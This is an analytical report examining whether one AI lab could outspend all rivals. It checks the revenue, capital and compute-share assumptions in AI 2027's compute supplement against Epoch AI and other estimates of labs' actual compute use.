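# Could one AI lab outspend all others? The revenue, capital and compute assumptions in AGI scenarios

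## How AGI scenarios make one lab dominant, and the money this takes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it might arrive, but several well-known forecasts describe a similar sequence of events. One American company pulls ahead of its competitors, uses its own AI for AI research, and reaches AGI some months before anyone else. This would take a great deal of computing equipment, and some forecasters estimate the cost, with figures as high as $1 trillion for one cluster in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024).

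The most detailed version is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published in April 2025. In 2026 its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, earns $35 billion, pays $40 billion for computing and uses equipment that cost about $200 billion. These figures depend on customers subscribing, investors covering the shortfall, and cloud companies building data centres and renting them to OpenBrain rather than a competitor. Whether real customers, investors and suppliers would behave this way is an economic question that can be studied separately from when AGI will arrive.

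### A dated story and a probability forecast

A scenario forecast is a story about the future with dates, actors and numbers, plus background documents giving the arguments for the numbers. *AI 2027* has supplements on computing, timelines, takeoff (the speed of progress once AI can do AI research), the goals of AI systems, and security. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for style, thinks many readers missed them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he says they make the project more than a good story.

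Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and three colleagues wrote the scenario's content in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing period by period to an ending. They then discarded that draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

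The *AI 2027* team also forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task a lab's best engineer can do, only faster and more cheaply. In the forum version of *AI 2027*, their model has 2027 as the most likely year (the mode) and 2028 as the median, the year by which the chance reaches one half. The median is later because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. A scenario has to pick one date, and *AI 2027* uses the mode. The team's personal medians ran from 2028 to 2030, and in July 2025 they pushed the model's median back by a year and a half. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

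The same caution applies to the revenue figures. Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute supplement, defended them on a forum under the username romeo. He argued that $140 billion of revenue for the leader in 2027 may even be conservative if AI improves as fast as it does in the scenario, but agreed that it would be a poor median forecast without that condition. The figures up to the end of 2026 are better supported, since the AI Futures Project reached them largely by extending existing trends in computing and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, it adjusts the trends upwards to allow for AI that speeds up its own development.

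In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project concedes that a scenario does not show which parts its writers are confident in. It also warns that people rate an event as more likely when they can picture it easily. A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If each of five steps had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about one in three.

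The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five contrasting futures without estimating how likely each is, because policymakers are meant to test plans against all of them. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, states that its goal is predictive accuracy, so it is fair to check its assumptions against the record. The British officials leave open how concentrated development of the most capable AI will become and how long any company's advantage will last. They do expect a few large technology companies to keep dominating development towards 2030, which is a much weaker claim than saying one company will dominate.

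### OpenBrain and its rivals

OpenBrain is a fictional company that stands for whichever American company leads. The AI Futures Project invented it to avoid singling out a real firm, and imagines the others 3 to 9 months behind. This time lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current position.

In the story, OpenBrain is building the biggest data centres ever in late 2025. Training its latest public model, Agent-0, took 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations in AI training), compared with 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4. The new data centres will allow training runs of 10²⁸ FLOP. Competitors are also spending heavily on giant data centres. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, because it expects to move faster the more of its research it automates.

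AI 2027 expresses the effect as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a lab with AI help makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. Overall progress speeds up less, because about half of it comes from adding computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about five times as fast.

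OpenBrain's rivals never drop out. In early 2026 several of them have public models that match or beat Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late that year, just as others seem to be catching up again, it releases a version that costs a tenth as much. From January 2027 it keeps its best models for internal use. In July the trailing American companies release systems that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind, well inside the original range. But research now runs at several times its old speed, so a six-month lag means a much larger gap in ability than it did in 2025.

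China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. It steals the weights of Agent-2 (the learned numbers that make up the model) in February 2027, which narrows the gap to two months by August, even though DeepCent has much less computing power. So even in the story, outspending a competitor does not guarantee a long lead.

The scenario also does not claim that OpenBrain drives every other lab out of business. Dean wrote in the forum discussion that he did not think a monopoly was necessary, because OpenBrain could turn its time lead into a significant market share. He added that OpenBrain's revenue is roughly the highest among all the labs, not a forecast for OpenAI, and that the lab with the best AI may not earn the most. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) uses OpenAI as the leader, but only to illustrate how things would look if it stayed ahead.

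### Labs, landlords and bills

A frontier lab develops some of the world's most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent, while Google DeepMind is part of a larger firm. All of them need AI compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Running a trained model, for customers or for the lab's own staff, is called inference.

Dean estimates that Nvidia's chips made up about 60 per cent of the AI compute shipped in 2023. Google's TPUs accounted for most of the rest. Many AI chips end up with hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave own some too. Dean separates the owners of compute from its end-users. Microsoft and Oracle rent capacity to OpenAI, and Amazon rents it to Anthropic, while Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI use their own data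 centres. A developer's compute share is the part of the world's working AI compute that it uses, whoever owns it. OpenBrain's share reaches 20 per cent by August 2027.

Newer chips do far more work than older ones, so Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips. One H100e is the rated processing speed of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia's later B200 equals 2.5 H100e, and he expects its Rubin chip to equal 6 in 2027. The unit suits training best, because inference often has to wait for data from memory, and rated speed reflects that only loosely. Chip counts in the news can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 contains two B200 chips, and in the forum discussion Dean conceded that a report of "100K GB200 GPUs" is easy to misread. It could mean 250,000 H100e if it counts individual B200 chips, or 500,000 if it counts GB200s.

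Compute spending is what a lab pays to use compute in a given period, mostly as rent to cloud companies. Capital expenditure (capex) is what a company pays to build or buy long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. In one of his forum calculations, Dean assumed a rent of $2.50 an hour for an H100, which comes to about $22,000 a year. He puts the total cost of owning one H100e in 2024 at $40,000. The owner must raise that money early and earn it back over the chip's life, which he assumes is roughly four years. When a lab rents, the cloud company bears the risk that the lab leaves or cannot pay.

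This explains how OpenBrain can have compute costs of $40 billion in 2026 but "capital expenditure" of $200 billion. The AI Futures Project defines the larger sum as the cost of owning the compute that OpenBrain uses. It is therefore a stock built up over several years, and most of it is on other companies' balance sheets. Dean expects the leading lab to start building its own data centres only in late 2026, and by his figures it still rents most of its compute at the end of 2027.

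Revenue can also be measured in two ways. Booked revenue is what a company earned over the year. Run rate is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate in December is much larger than its booked revenue for the year. Dean's own figures for 2026 show how easily the two are confused. He has the leader booking $45 billion over the year and ending it at a run rate of $50 billion. But if revenue triples every year at a steady pace, booking $45 billion implies a December run rate of about $74 billion, and a December run rate of $50 billion implies booking only about $30 billion. The scenario itself uses $35 billion, which is closer to that $30 billion.

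Investors provide money in return for a stake in a lab, and some of them are also suppliers. Dean describes Microsoft and Amazon as investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs to which they rent compute. Customers pay for subscriptions or by usage. A customer that uses two or more competing providers at once is multi-homing, so its spending does not all go to the leader.

### The argument in five premises

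The financial case for OpenBrain has five premises. This report pieces them together from the scenario, the compute supplement and the authors' replies to critics, because the AI Futures Project does not set out the case as a formal argument.

1. The leader's revenue grows several-fold a year; Dean projects roughly a tripling. See *Revenue growth: what the scenarios assumed and what the labs earned*.
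2. Investors cover what revenue does not. See *How much a lab can spend on compute from what it earns* and *Outside capital and the trillion-dollar buildout*.
3. Suppliers sell the leader a rising share of the world's compute. See *How AI 2027 gives its leading lab a fifth of the world's compute*, *How much of the world's AI compute the largest developers use* and *Cloud and chip companies that supply several labs*.
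4. Rivals cannot match this, so the spending ratio (the leader's compute spending, or compute, divided by that of the next developer) climbs well above one. See *Investors who own shares in several rival labs*, *Customers who use several AI providers* and *What a funding squeeze would do to the gap between labs*.
5. The extra compute becomes a lasting lead. See *How many months of lead a spending advantage buys*.

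The premises form a loop in which a better model brings in revenue, revenue attracts capital, capital pays for compute, and compute produces the next model. In a footnote, Dean expects a lead to compound in this way, through revenue and through automated research, but he calls this relatively uncertain and allows that his "leading AI company" can stand for the top one to three companies. If three labs move through the loop at about the same speed, premises 1 to 3 can hold for all of them while premise 4 fails, and none outspends the others by much.

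When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the future would more likely bring many competing models than one or two, Kokotajlo replied that AI has strong returns to scale, that winner-take-all dynamics will intensify once AI accelerates its own development, and that small outfits will find it very hard to compete with giant data centres. This is a good reason to expect small outfits to fall behind, but a much weaker reason to expect the leader to pull away from a second company with giant data centres of its own. In the same reply, Kokotajlo said that the team's wargames usually include a handful of close followers, much as in the real industry.

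Premises 1 and 5 are also in tension, because a chip that is serving a paying customer is not running a research experiment. Dean projects that the share of the leader's compute that serves customers will fall from 28 per cent in 2026 to 13 per cent at the end of 2027, while revenue triples. He argues that total compute grows so fast that the smaller share still gives customers far more than before. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, are less sure. They work at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project. They found a plausible but uncertain path to $100 billion of revenue by mid-2027, but they doubt that many labs would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use, given how much OpenAI had talked about consumer revenue. OpenBrain withholds its best models for the first half of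 2027, so a rival that sold its own best model in those months could win some of the customers whose money premise 1 assigns to the leader.

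## How AI 2027 gives its leading lab a fifth of the world's compute

OpenBrain's compute depends on how much AI compute the world has and what share of it chip owners let one lab use. Dean forecasts both and multiplies them. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, he expects the world's stock to grow about tenfold and the leading lab's share about fourfold, to a fifth, so the lab finishes with roughly 40 times the compute it started with.

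A tenfold rise in the world's stock of compute helps every developer that keeps its share, so it cannot put one lab ahead of another. A lab can pull ahead only if its share rises faster than the next developer's.

### How the world gets to 100 million H100e

Dean counts a chip as AI compute if it passes one threshold for rated speed and another for rated speed per unit of chip area. Both thresholds are just below the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021. He summarizes the definition as any chip at least a quarter as efficient as an H100. By this definition, the world had about 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, 8.5 million a year later and 10 million in March 2025. He projects 18 million for the end of 2025, 40 million for 2026 and 100 million for 2027, which is growth of about 2.25 times a year.

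Part of this growth comes from better chips. A bigger chip can be faster but uses more of a factory's output, so Dean tracks speed per unit of area. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, found that this had improved by about 1.35 times a year, and he extends the trend. He checks it against Nvidia's planned Rubin chip, which should be six times as fast as the H100 on about 2.4 times the area. That is 2.5 times the speed per unit of area, or about 1.35 times a year over three years. The check is weaker than it looks, because Nvidia had not yet released Rubin and Dean had to estimate its speed himself. He attributes its gain over the B200 to a larger chip, a denser manufacturing process and miscellaneous improvements. Together these multiply to about 2.2, but he uses a gain of 2.4.

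The rest comes from making more chips, about 1.65 times as much chip area each year. An AI chip needs a silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory (HBM, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly) and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Wafer supply does not limit production before 2028. In 2023 AI chips took at most 3 per cent of the output of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips. Dean calculates that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 per cent of those lines by 2027. In a chart in AI 2027's *Research* pages, wafer output grows only 1.1 times a year, but the share used for AI grows 1.5 times a year.

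Packaging and memory have no such slack, since AI chips already use most of TSMC's advanced packaging. TSMC planned to multiply that capacity by 1.6 each year, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, expected demand to grow at the same rate. Dean thinks both companies will do better and double their capacity each year. He then divides by 1.2 because production is getting harder, with memory stacks going from 8 layers to 12 and 16 and more units coming out faulty. The result is about 1.65, close to the 1.6 in the companies' own projections.

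Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23, which AI 2027 rounds to 2.25. The growth is uneven across the three years, with factories producing 60 million H100e in 2027 alone, more than the whole stock at the end of 2026. If half of that year's output slipped into 2028, the world would finish 2027 with about 70 million.

Dean's figure of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 has held up well so far. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts world capacity at 17.1 million, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. According to the Stanford institute, capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, so Dean's assumption of 2.25 times a year already allowed for a marked slowdown.

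### From 5 per cent to 20 per cent

Dean starts with OpenAI because its computing bills had leaked into the press. He infers from them that it rented about 250,000 H100s on average in 2024 and about 460,000 by December, or 5 per cent of the world's stock. The leading lab's share is then 6 per cent while it trains Agent-0, 9 per cent for Agent-1, 14 per cent for Agent-2 and 18 per cent for Agent-4 in late 2027, and it reaches 20 per cent by the end of that year.

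His growth rates do not quite reach 20 per cent. He says in one place that the share grows 1.5 times a year and in another 1.4 times. Starting from 5 per cent, three years at 1.5 gives 17 per cent and three years at 1.4 gives 14 per cent, while reaching 20 per cent takes nearly 1.6. The headline growth of 3.4 times a year is 2.25 multiplied by 1.5, and comes to 39 times over three years. That is a reasonable summary, since all the parts of the calculation are rounded.

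Packaging and memory limit how many chips factories can make, so a larger share for one user means a smaller share for others. Dean starts with the buyers. He takes the capital spending that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta had announced for 2025 and assumes that a larger proportion of it will go to AI servers than in 2024. Microsoft's proportion rises from 55 to 70 per cent, for example, and Amazon's from 33 to 48. Together with xAI, these companies would gain 9.7 million H100e in 2025, out of world production of 11 million. In 2024 the same five gained about 3.3 million out of 5 million. All other buyers' share of new chips would therefore fall from a third to about an eighth.

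Dean expects the owners to diverge after that:

- Microsoft's share of the world's AI compute rises from 13 to 18 per cent, because OpenAI keeps asking for more.
- Amazon also reaches 18 per cent, supported by demand from Anthropic.
- xAI goes from 2 to 9 per cent, with about $100 billion of hardware, some AI revenue and Musk's backing.
- Google slips from 21 to 18 per cent. It already has more compute than the others and so expands less quickly.
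- Meta falls from 12 to 9 per cent, since its mostly open models bring in too little revenue to justify more.
- Smaller American owners, including Oracle and CoreWeave, drop from 18 to 9 per cent.

Dean also has the leading lab spending about $90 billion on its own data centres to acquire about 6 per cent of the world's compute, which matches 6 million H100e at his 2027 cost of $15,000 each. The price excludes the lab's chip design costs. The lab still owns less compute than xAI and rents the other 14 points of its 20 per cent share. Anthropic uses another 11 per cent. If both labs rent these chips from American companies other than Google, Meta and xAI, they will use more than half of the compute those companies own.

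The other big change is in how Google and Meta use their chips. Dean estimates that in 2024 each used only about 30 per cent of its AI chips to develop AGI. Most of the rest ran recommendation systems, which choose what users see. He projects that by the end of 2027 Google will use 90 per cent for AGI development and Meta 80 per cent. Google's AGI teams could therefore go from 6 to 16 per cent of the world's compute without the company raising outside money or owning a larger share of the world's chips.

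Other American users' share of the world's compute falls from 23 to 11 per cent, and that of users outside America and China falls from 18 to 11. Dean calls this crowding out, but the other American users would still have more than five times as much compute as before, since 23 per cent of 8.5 million is about 2 million H100e and 11 per cent of 100 million is 11 million. Their compute would grow more slowly than the labs'. In Dean's account, the labs can outbid other users because they will be earning tens of billions of dollars a year by then, an assumption that *Revenue growth: what the scenarios assumed and what the labs earned* examines.

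### A group of large users

The table shows Dean's estimates of the developers' shares of world AI compute, with OpenAI standing in for OpenBrain, the leader. The last two columns give OpenAI's share divided by each competitor's.

| User | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | OpenAI's multiple, 2024 | OpenAI's multiple, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | – | – |
| Google (AGI work) | 6% | 16% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
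| xAI | 2% | 12% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| China (all AGI work) | 2–3% | 12% | 1.7–2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Meta (AGI work) | 4% | 6% | 1.25 | 3.3 |

In 2024 OpenAI had slightly less compute than Google. After three years of very fast growth, it has a quarter more at the end of 2027, a spending ratio of 1.25. xAI narrows its gap with OpenAI over the same period. Dean's summary similarly gives the largest two or three AGI developers 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute each.

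The five American developers' combined share of the world's compute rises from about 21 to about 65 per cent, while OpenAI's share of the group's compute rises only from 24 to 31 per cent. The 40-fold increase in OpenAI's compute therefore combines a tenfold rise in the world's stock, a roughly threefold rise in the five developers' share of it, and a rise of about 1.3 times in OpenAI's share of the group's compute. Someone could accept almost all of the forecast and still not expect one lab to outspend the rest by much.

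The ratio depends heavily on how much compute Google has and how much of it goes to AGI work. Dean doesn't derive the 90 per cent that Google is assumed to give to AGI work, and the company has other uses for its chips. If Google gave 60 per cent instead, its AGI teams would have about 11 per cent of the world's compute, xAI would be second, and OpenAI's ratio would be 1.7. If Google kept its 2024 share of the world's chips and still gave 90 per cent to AGI work, its AGI teams would have 19 per cent of the world's compute, nearly level with OpenAI. The 90 per cent figure isn't extravagant, since it would leave Google more compute for its other work than it had for that work in 2024 (about 1.8 million H100e, compared with 1.2 million).

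Dean's figures for xAI also contain a mistake. He says the company keeps using all the compute it owns, but he has it owning 9 per cent and using 12. Once the remaining work at Google, Meta and the Chinese companies is included, the user shares add up to about 104 per cent, and lowering xAI's share to 9 removes most of the excess. OpenAI would then use 2.2 times as much compute as xAI, and its lead over Google would not change.

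To have twice as much compute as Google, OpenAI would need 32 per cent of the world's stock, which means adding 12 million H100e. At Dean's 2027 price, that equipment would cost $180 billion, twice what he assumes the leader spends on its own data centres. It would also take a fifth of all the AI compute produced that year.

The ratio between two labs' spending could differ from the ratio between their compute. In 2024 Google, which has its own TPUs, added about 1 million H100e for $22 billion, while Microsoft spent $32 billion on 800,000. OpenAI might therefore spend much more than Google and get only a little more compute. Dean expects this price gap to shrink quickly, with Google paying about $20,000 per H100e and Microsoft $23,000 in 2025.

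The story in AI Futures Project's scenario is consistent with the supplement on this point. When OpenBrain reaches 20 per cent of the world's compute, all American companies together have 70 per cent, so the others have two and a half times as much as OpenBrain. The story contains one way for OpenBrain to reach half of the world's compute, through government action rather than customers or investors. The White House draws up plans to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the President powers over private industry, to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. According to a footnote, this would be a "political and legal nightmare" if the trailing companies' chief executives resisted.

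AI 2027 starts OpenBrain with about 50 per cent more compute than Dean's supplement supports. In its footnotes, the scenario puts the company's data centre network in late 2025 at 2.5 million H100e, at a cost of $100 billion so far, with construction under way to at least double it during 2026. Dean has the leading lab using about 9 per cent of 18 million H100e at that time, or 1.6 million. The two accounts converge by 2027.

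### What the forecast takes from the story

Dean says that his estimates of chip production and of who will have the chips are relatively informed and mostly independent of AI 2027's plot. His estimates of how the lab divides its compute, how many AI researchers it runs, and what it earns and pays (see *How much a lab can spend on compute from what it earns*) depend much more on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario. His labels are not entirely consistent, because he also calls the financial section an informed forecast in a status note at its head, and labels only the division of compute inside the lab a best guess.

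The plot of AI 2027 affects its estimate of the world's compute stock in only one way. In 2027, AI helps to design better chips, which raises average speed per unit of area to 2.4 times the H100's instead of 2.2. Without that help, factories would make about 55 million H100e in 2027 instead of 60 million, and the world would end the year with about 95 million.

The leading lab's share depends more on the scenario's plot. Dean expects the lab to build its own data centres because it will have reached a revenue run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026 and because its AI will help it to design specialised chips in 2027. The second reason comes directly from the scenario. Without these data centres or extra rented compute in their place, the lab would have 14 per cent of the world's compute, less than Google. The increases at Microsoft and Amazon also assume that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep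 needing more compute, which they will do only if their models sell or somebody keeps lending them money.

Even the starting figures are rough. For early 2024 Epoch AI had estimated that Google owned between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100e, or 10 to 35 per cent of a world total of 4 million, and Dean chose a point near the middle. An error that large in Google's starting position affects the ratio between the top two labs more than anything Dean says about packaging or memory. For OpenAI he had newspaper reports of its costs, which are better evidence but still indirect. Epoch AI does find, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, that OpenAI and Anthropic have lately been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

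### Later versions of the forecast

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that progress in 2025, on the measures it could quantify, had run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted. If that continued, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expected it to come later than this adjustment implies, because it also forecast slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers. Its next scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends a course of action and does not try to predict. It has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's expected dates slightly earlier again.

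The AI 2027 project has also lowered its estimate of the world's compute. Its 2025 spreadsheet projected 435 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing by 2030, measured by the electricity it needs. A newer forecast by the project puts the figure for that year at 300 GW. This figure appears in an early draft of the compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's position in AI that follows the method of AI 2027.

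*Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues, 2026) adopts Dean's model of the world's compute stock because, as the paper notes, the model does not assume that his other predictions about AI are right. The paper extends the model to about 370 GW in 2031, with growth falling from 3.4 times a year in the past to 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031. The limit shifts from packaging and memory to the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. *Europe 2031* estimates that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031, in theory enough to make 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI chips, the total would be 390 to 430 GW, a little above the paper's forecast. Dean similarly expected a wafer shortage to slow the growth of chip output from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year after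 2027.

Slower growth in the world's total compute makes the leader's own growth much harder to sustain. If a lab's compute multiplies by 3.4 each year while the world's multiplies by 1.25, the lab's share multiplies by 2.7. Starting from 20 per cent, it would need 54 per cent of the world's compute after one year and more than all of it after two. The leader's growth would therefore have to slow sharply soon after the forecast ends, unless it took chips from its rivals on a scale that AI 2027 envisages only with the government's help.

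*Europe 2031* divides its total by region, not by developer, so it cannot be used to check the 1.25 ratio. The AI Futures Project's newer forecast put 87 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States and 11 per cent in China in 2026, changing to 84 per cent and 16 per cent respectively by the end of the decade. Juijn and colleagues thought this left too little for everywhere else. Using a list of known and announced data centres, they estimate that Europe will have about 5 per cent in 2031, other countries 11 per cent and China 15 per cent, which leaves a little under 70 per cent for the United States. An American lab can rent a data centre in Norway or the United Arab Emirates, so even an accurate regional count would be of little help in working out which lab uses the chips.

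Their choice of unit matters especially for China, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Juijn and colleagues note that China has about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100e. Dean, who also used H100e, estimated that China was using about 14 per cent at the end of 2024. Some of the difference may come from chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or use in Malaysia and Singapore. Dean tried to include these chips, but a count of Chinese owners could miss them. If 5 per cent is nearer the truth, Dean's figure of 12 per cent for Chinese AGI developers in 2027 is too high, and American labs would have more of the world's compute to compete over.

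## How much of the world's AI compute the largest developers use

Dean estimated that OpenAI used 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and forecast that it would use 20 per cent by the end of 2027. Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American labs were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI probably used the most, by about a tenth, but Google DeepMind could easily have used more.

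A developer's share of the world's AI compute is the compute it uses divided by all the AI compute working on the same date. Nobody reports either figure in H100 equivalents (H100e). Estimating them requires deciding which compute to attribute to each developer and which chips to count as working. These decisions can change a lab's share by more than the gap between the top two labs.

### Whose compute, and which chips

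Ownership of AI chips is easier to estimate than use, but it is a misleading way to rank developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute to five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Google owns about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic would barely appear in the ranking because they own hardly any of the chips they use. Google's chips amount to nearly three times the compute OpenAI uses, but Google rents many of them to cloud customers, including Anthropic, and uses others for search and advertising.

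Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the compute each lab has available for research, training and inference, including chips it has rented but left idle. So far the estimates cover only American labs, because Epoch AI knows that part of the industry best.

Some chips that companies have bought are not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mostly counts a chip when its maker books the sale. That may be when the chip reaches a server assembler, weeks or months before it starts running. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025.

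Because the industry's compute triples in a year, estimates of how much is in use depend heavily on how long chips take to install. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were working if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The sales total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in March 2026, after Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had made, the estimate of that number fell from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds the compute of an H100, so the correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, more than xAI was using at the time.

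The hardest choice is whether to count the compute used when cloud companies run a lab's models on their own servers and sell access to them, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models and Amazon does with Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each lab's own accounts. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, so the estimate includes it. It is about a tenth of Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI paid for none of the compute behind Microsoft's sales and booked only a fifth of the revenue, so the estimate leaves out that compute, which could have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

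The labs' accounts therefore make OpenAI's lead over Anthropic look smaller than it would if both labs counted compute the same way. Published estimates give OpenAI about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute. The ratio would be 1.6 if the compute that cloud companies use to host the labs' models were excluded for both, and could be as high as 1.8 if it were included for both. Excluding it is better for judging dominance, because a lab cannot train its next model on servers that Microsoft runs for its own customers.

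### From OpenAI's electricity to its chips

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its compute over several years, which it reported as electrical power. It finished 2023 with 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, which tripled to 0.6 GW over the next year and roughly tripled again, to 1.9 GW, during 2025. To convert power into compute, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents almost entirely Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts. The chips OpenAI adds each year should then resemble what Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing for the time needed to install them.

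An H100 in a working server needs about 1,450 watts once networking and other computing equipment are included. A chip from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much work. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e of the older chips or 1,210 H100e of the newer ones. Epoch AI infers a mix of about three older chips for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025, and with that mix one megawatt runs about 945 H100e. At that rate, 1,900 megawatts can run 1.8 million H100e.

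The full calculation runs a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The largest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by its power figures. They probably cover only computing equipment, but Epoch AI gives a 10 per cent chance that they also include cooling and other building loads, in which case OpenAI would have had little more than 1 million H100e.

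OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100e, while its power rose about ninefold. Better chips account for the difference.

OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its reported spending on cloud compute, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divides by the hourly price of a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, very close to the other method's result, but 506,000 instead of 384,000 for the end of 2024. The estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore fairly secure, but growth during that year could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.5 times, depending on the method.

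### What Google, Meta and Anthropic give their labs

DeepMind's compute is much harder to estimate because Google does not publish how much of its fleet its AI lab uses. The calculation in the Epoch AI documentation has three steps:

1. Google owned about 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million of its own TPUs, or 4.98 million in all.
2. About 69 per cent of these were installed and running, which leaves 3.42 million.
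3. DeepMind used about 46 per cent of the running chips, or 1.58 million.

The estimate that DeepMind uses 46 per cent of Google's machine-learning compute has one good piece of evidence behind it. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of that compute went to the cloud business in 2025. This half includes the servers that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the half Google keeps for internal use.

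Some financial evidence suggests that Google DeepMind receives a large allocation of compute. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported almost $17 billion in 2025 in a spending category it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute. Google also pays much less for the same amount of compute, because it designs its own chips and pays no cloud company a profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays perhaps less than $1 per H100e-hour, so even a smaller budget could have bought DeepMind as much research compute as OpenAI had.

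Google has many profitable uses for its chips outside DeepMind, including an advertising business about the size of Meta's. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's compute at between about a third and two-thirds, with a central guess of 46 per cent. At 51 per cent, DeepMind would have had as much compute as OpenAI. The order of the top two labs therefore depends on how Google's management divides its chips, which outsiders cannot see.

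For Meta, the same method starts with 2.31 million H100e owned, of which 1.72 million are running. About half of those go to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, and most of the rest are used to choose posts and advertisements for users. A little rented compute brings the lab's total to about 1 million. The split is based on analysts' estimates and Meta's remark in early 2025 that most of that year's investment would go to its core business. Epoch AI calls its range for the split "pretty rough".

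The main evidence on Anthropic's compute is an OpenAI memo from spring 2026, described in Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. In it, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had ended 2025 with 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. As Anthropic's biggest competitor, OpenAI had a reason to make the gap look large. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, which suggests an even larger gap. To explain the discrepancy, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google.

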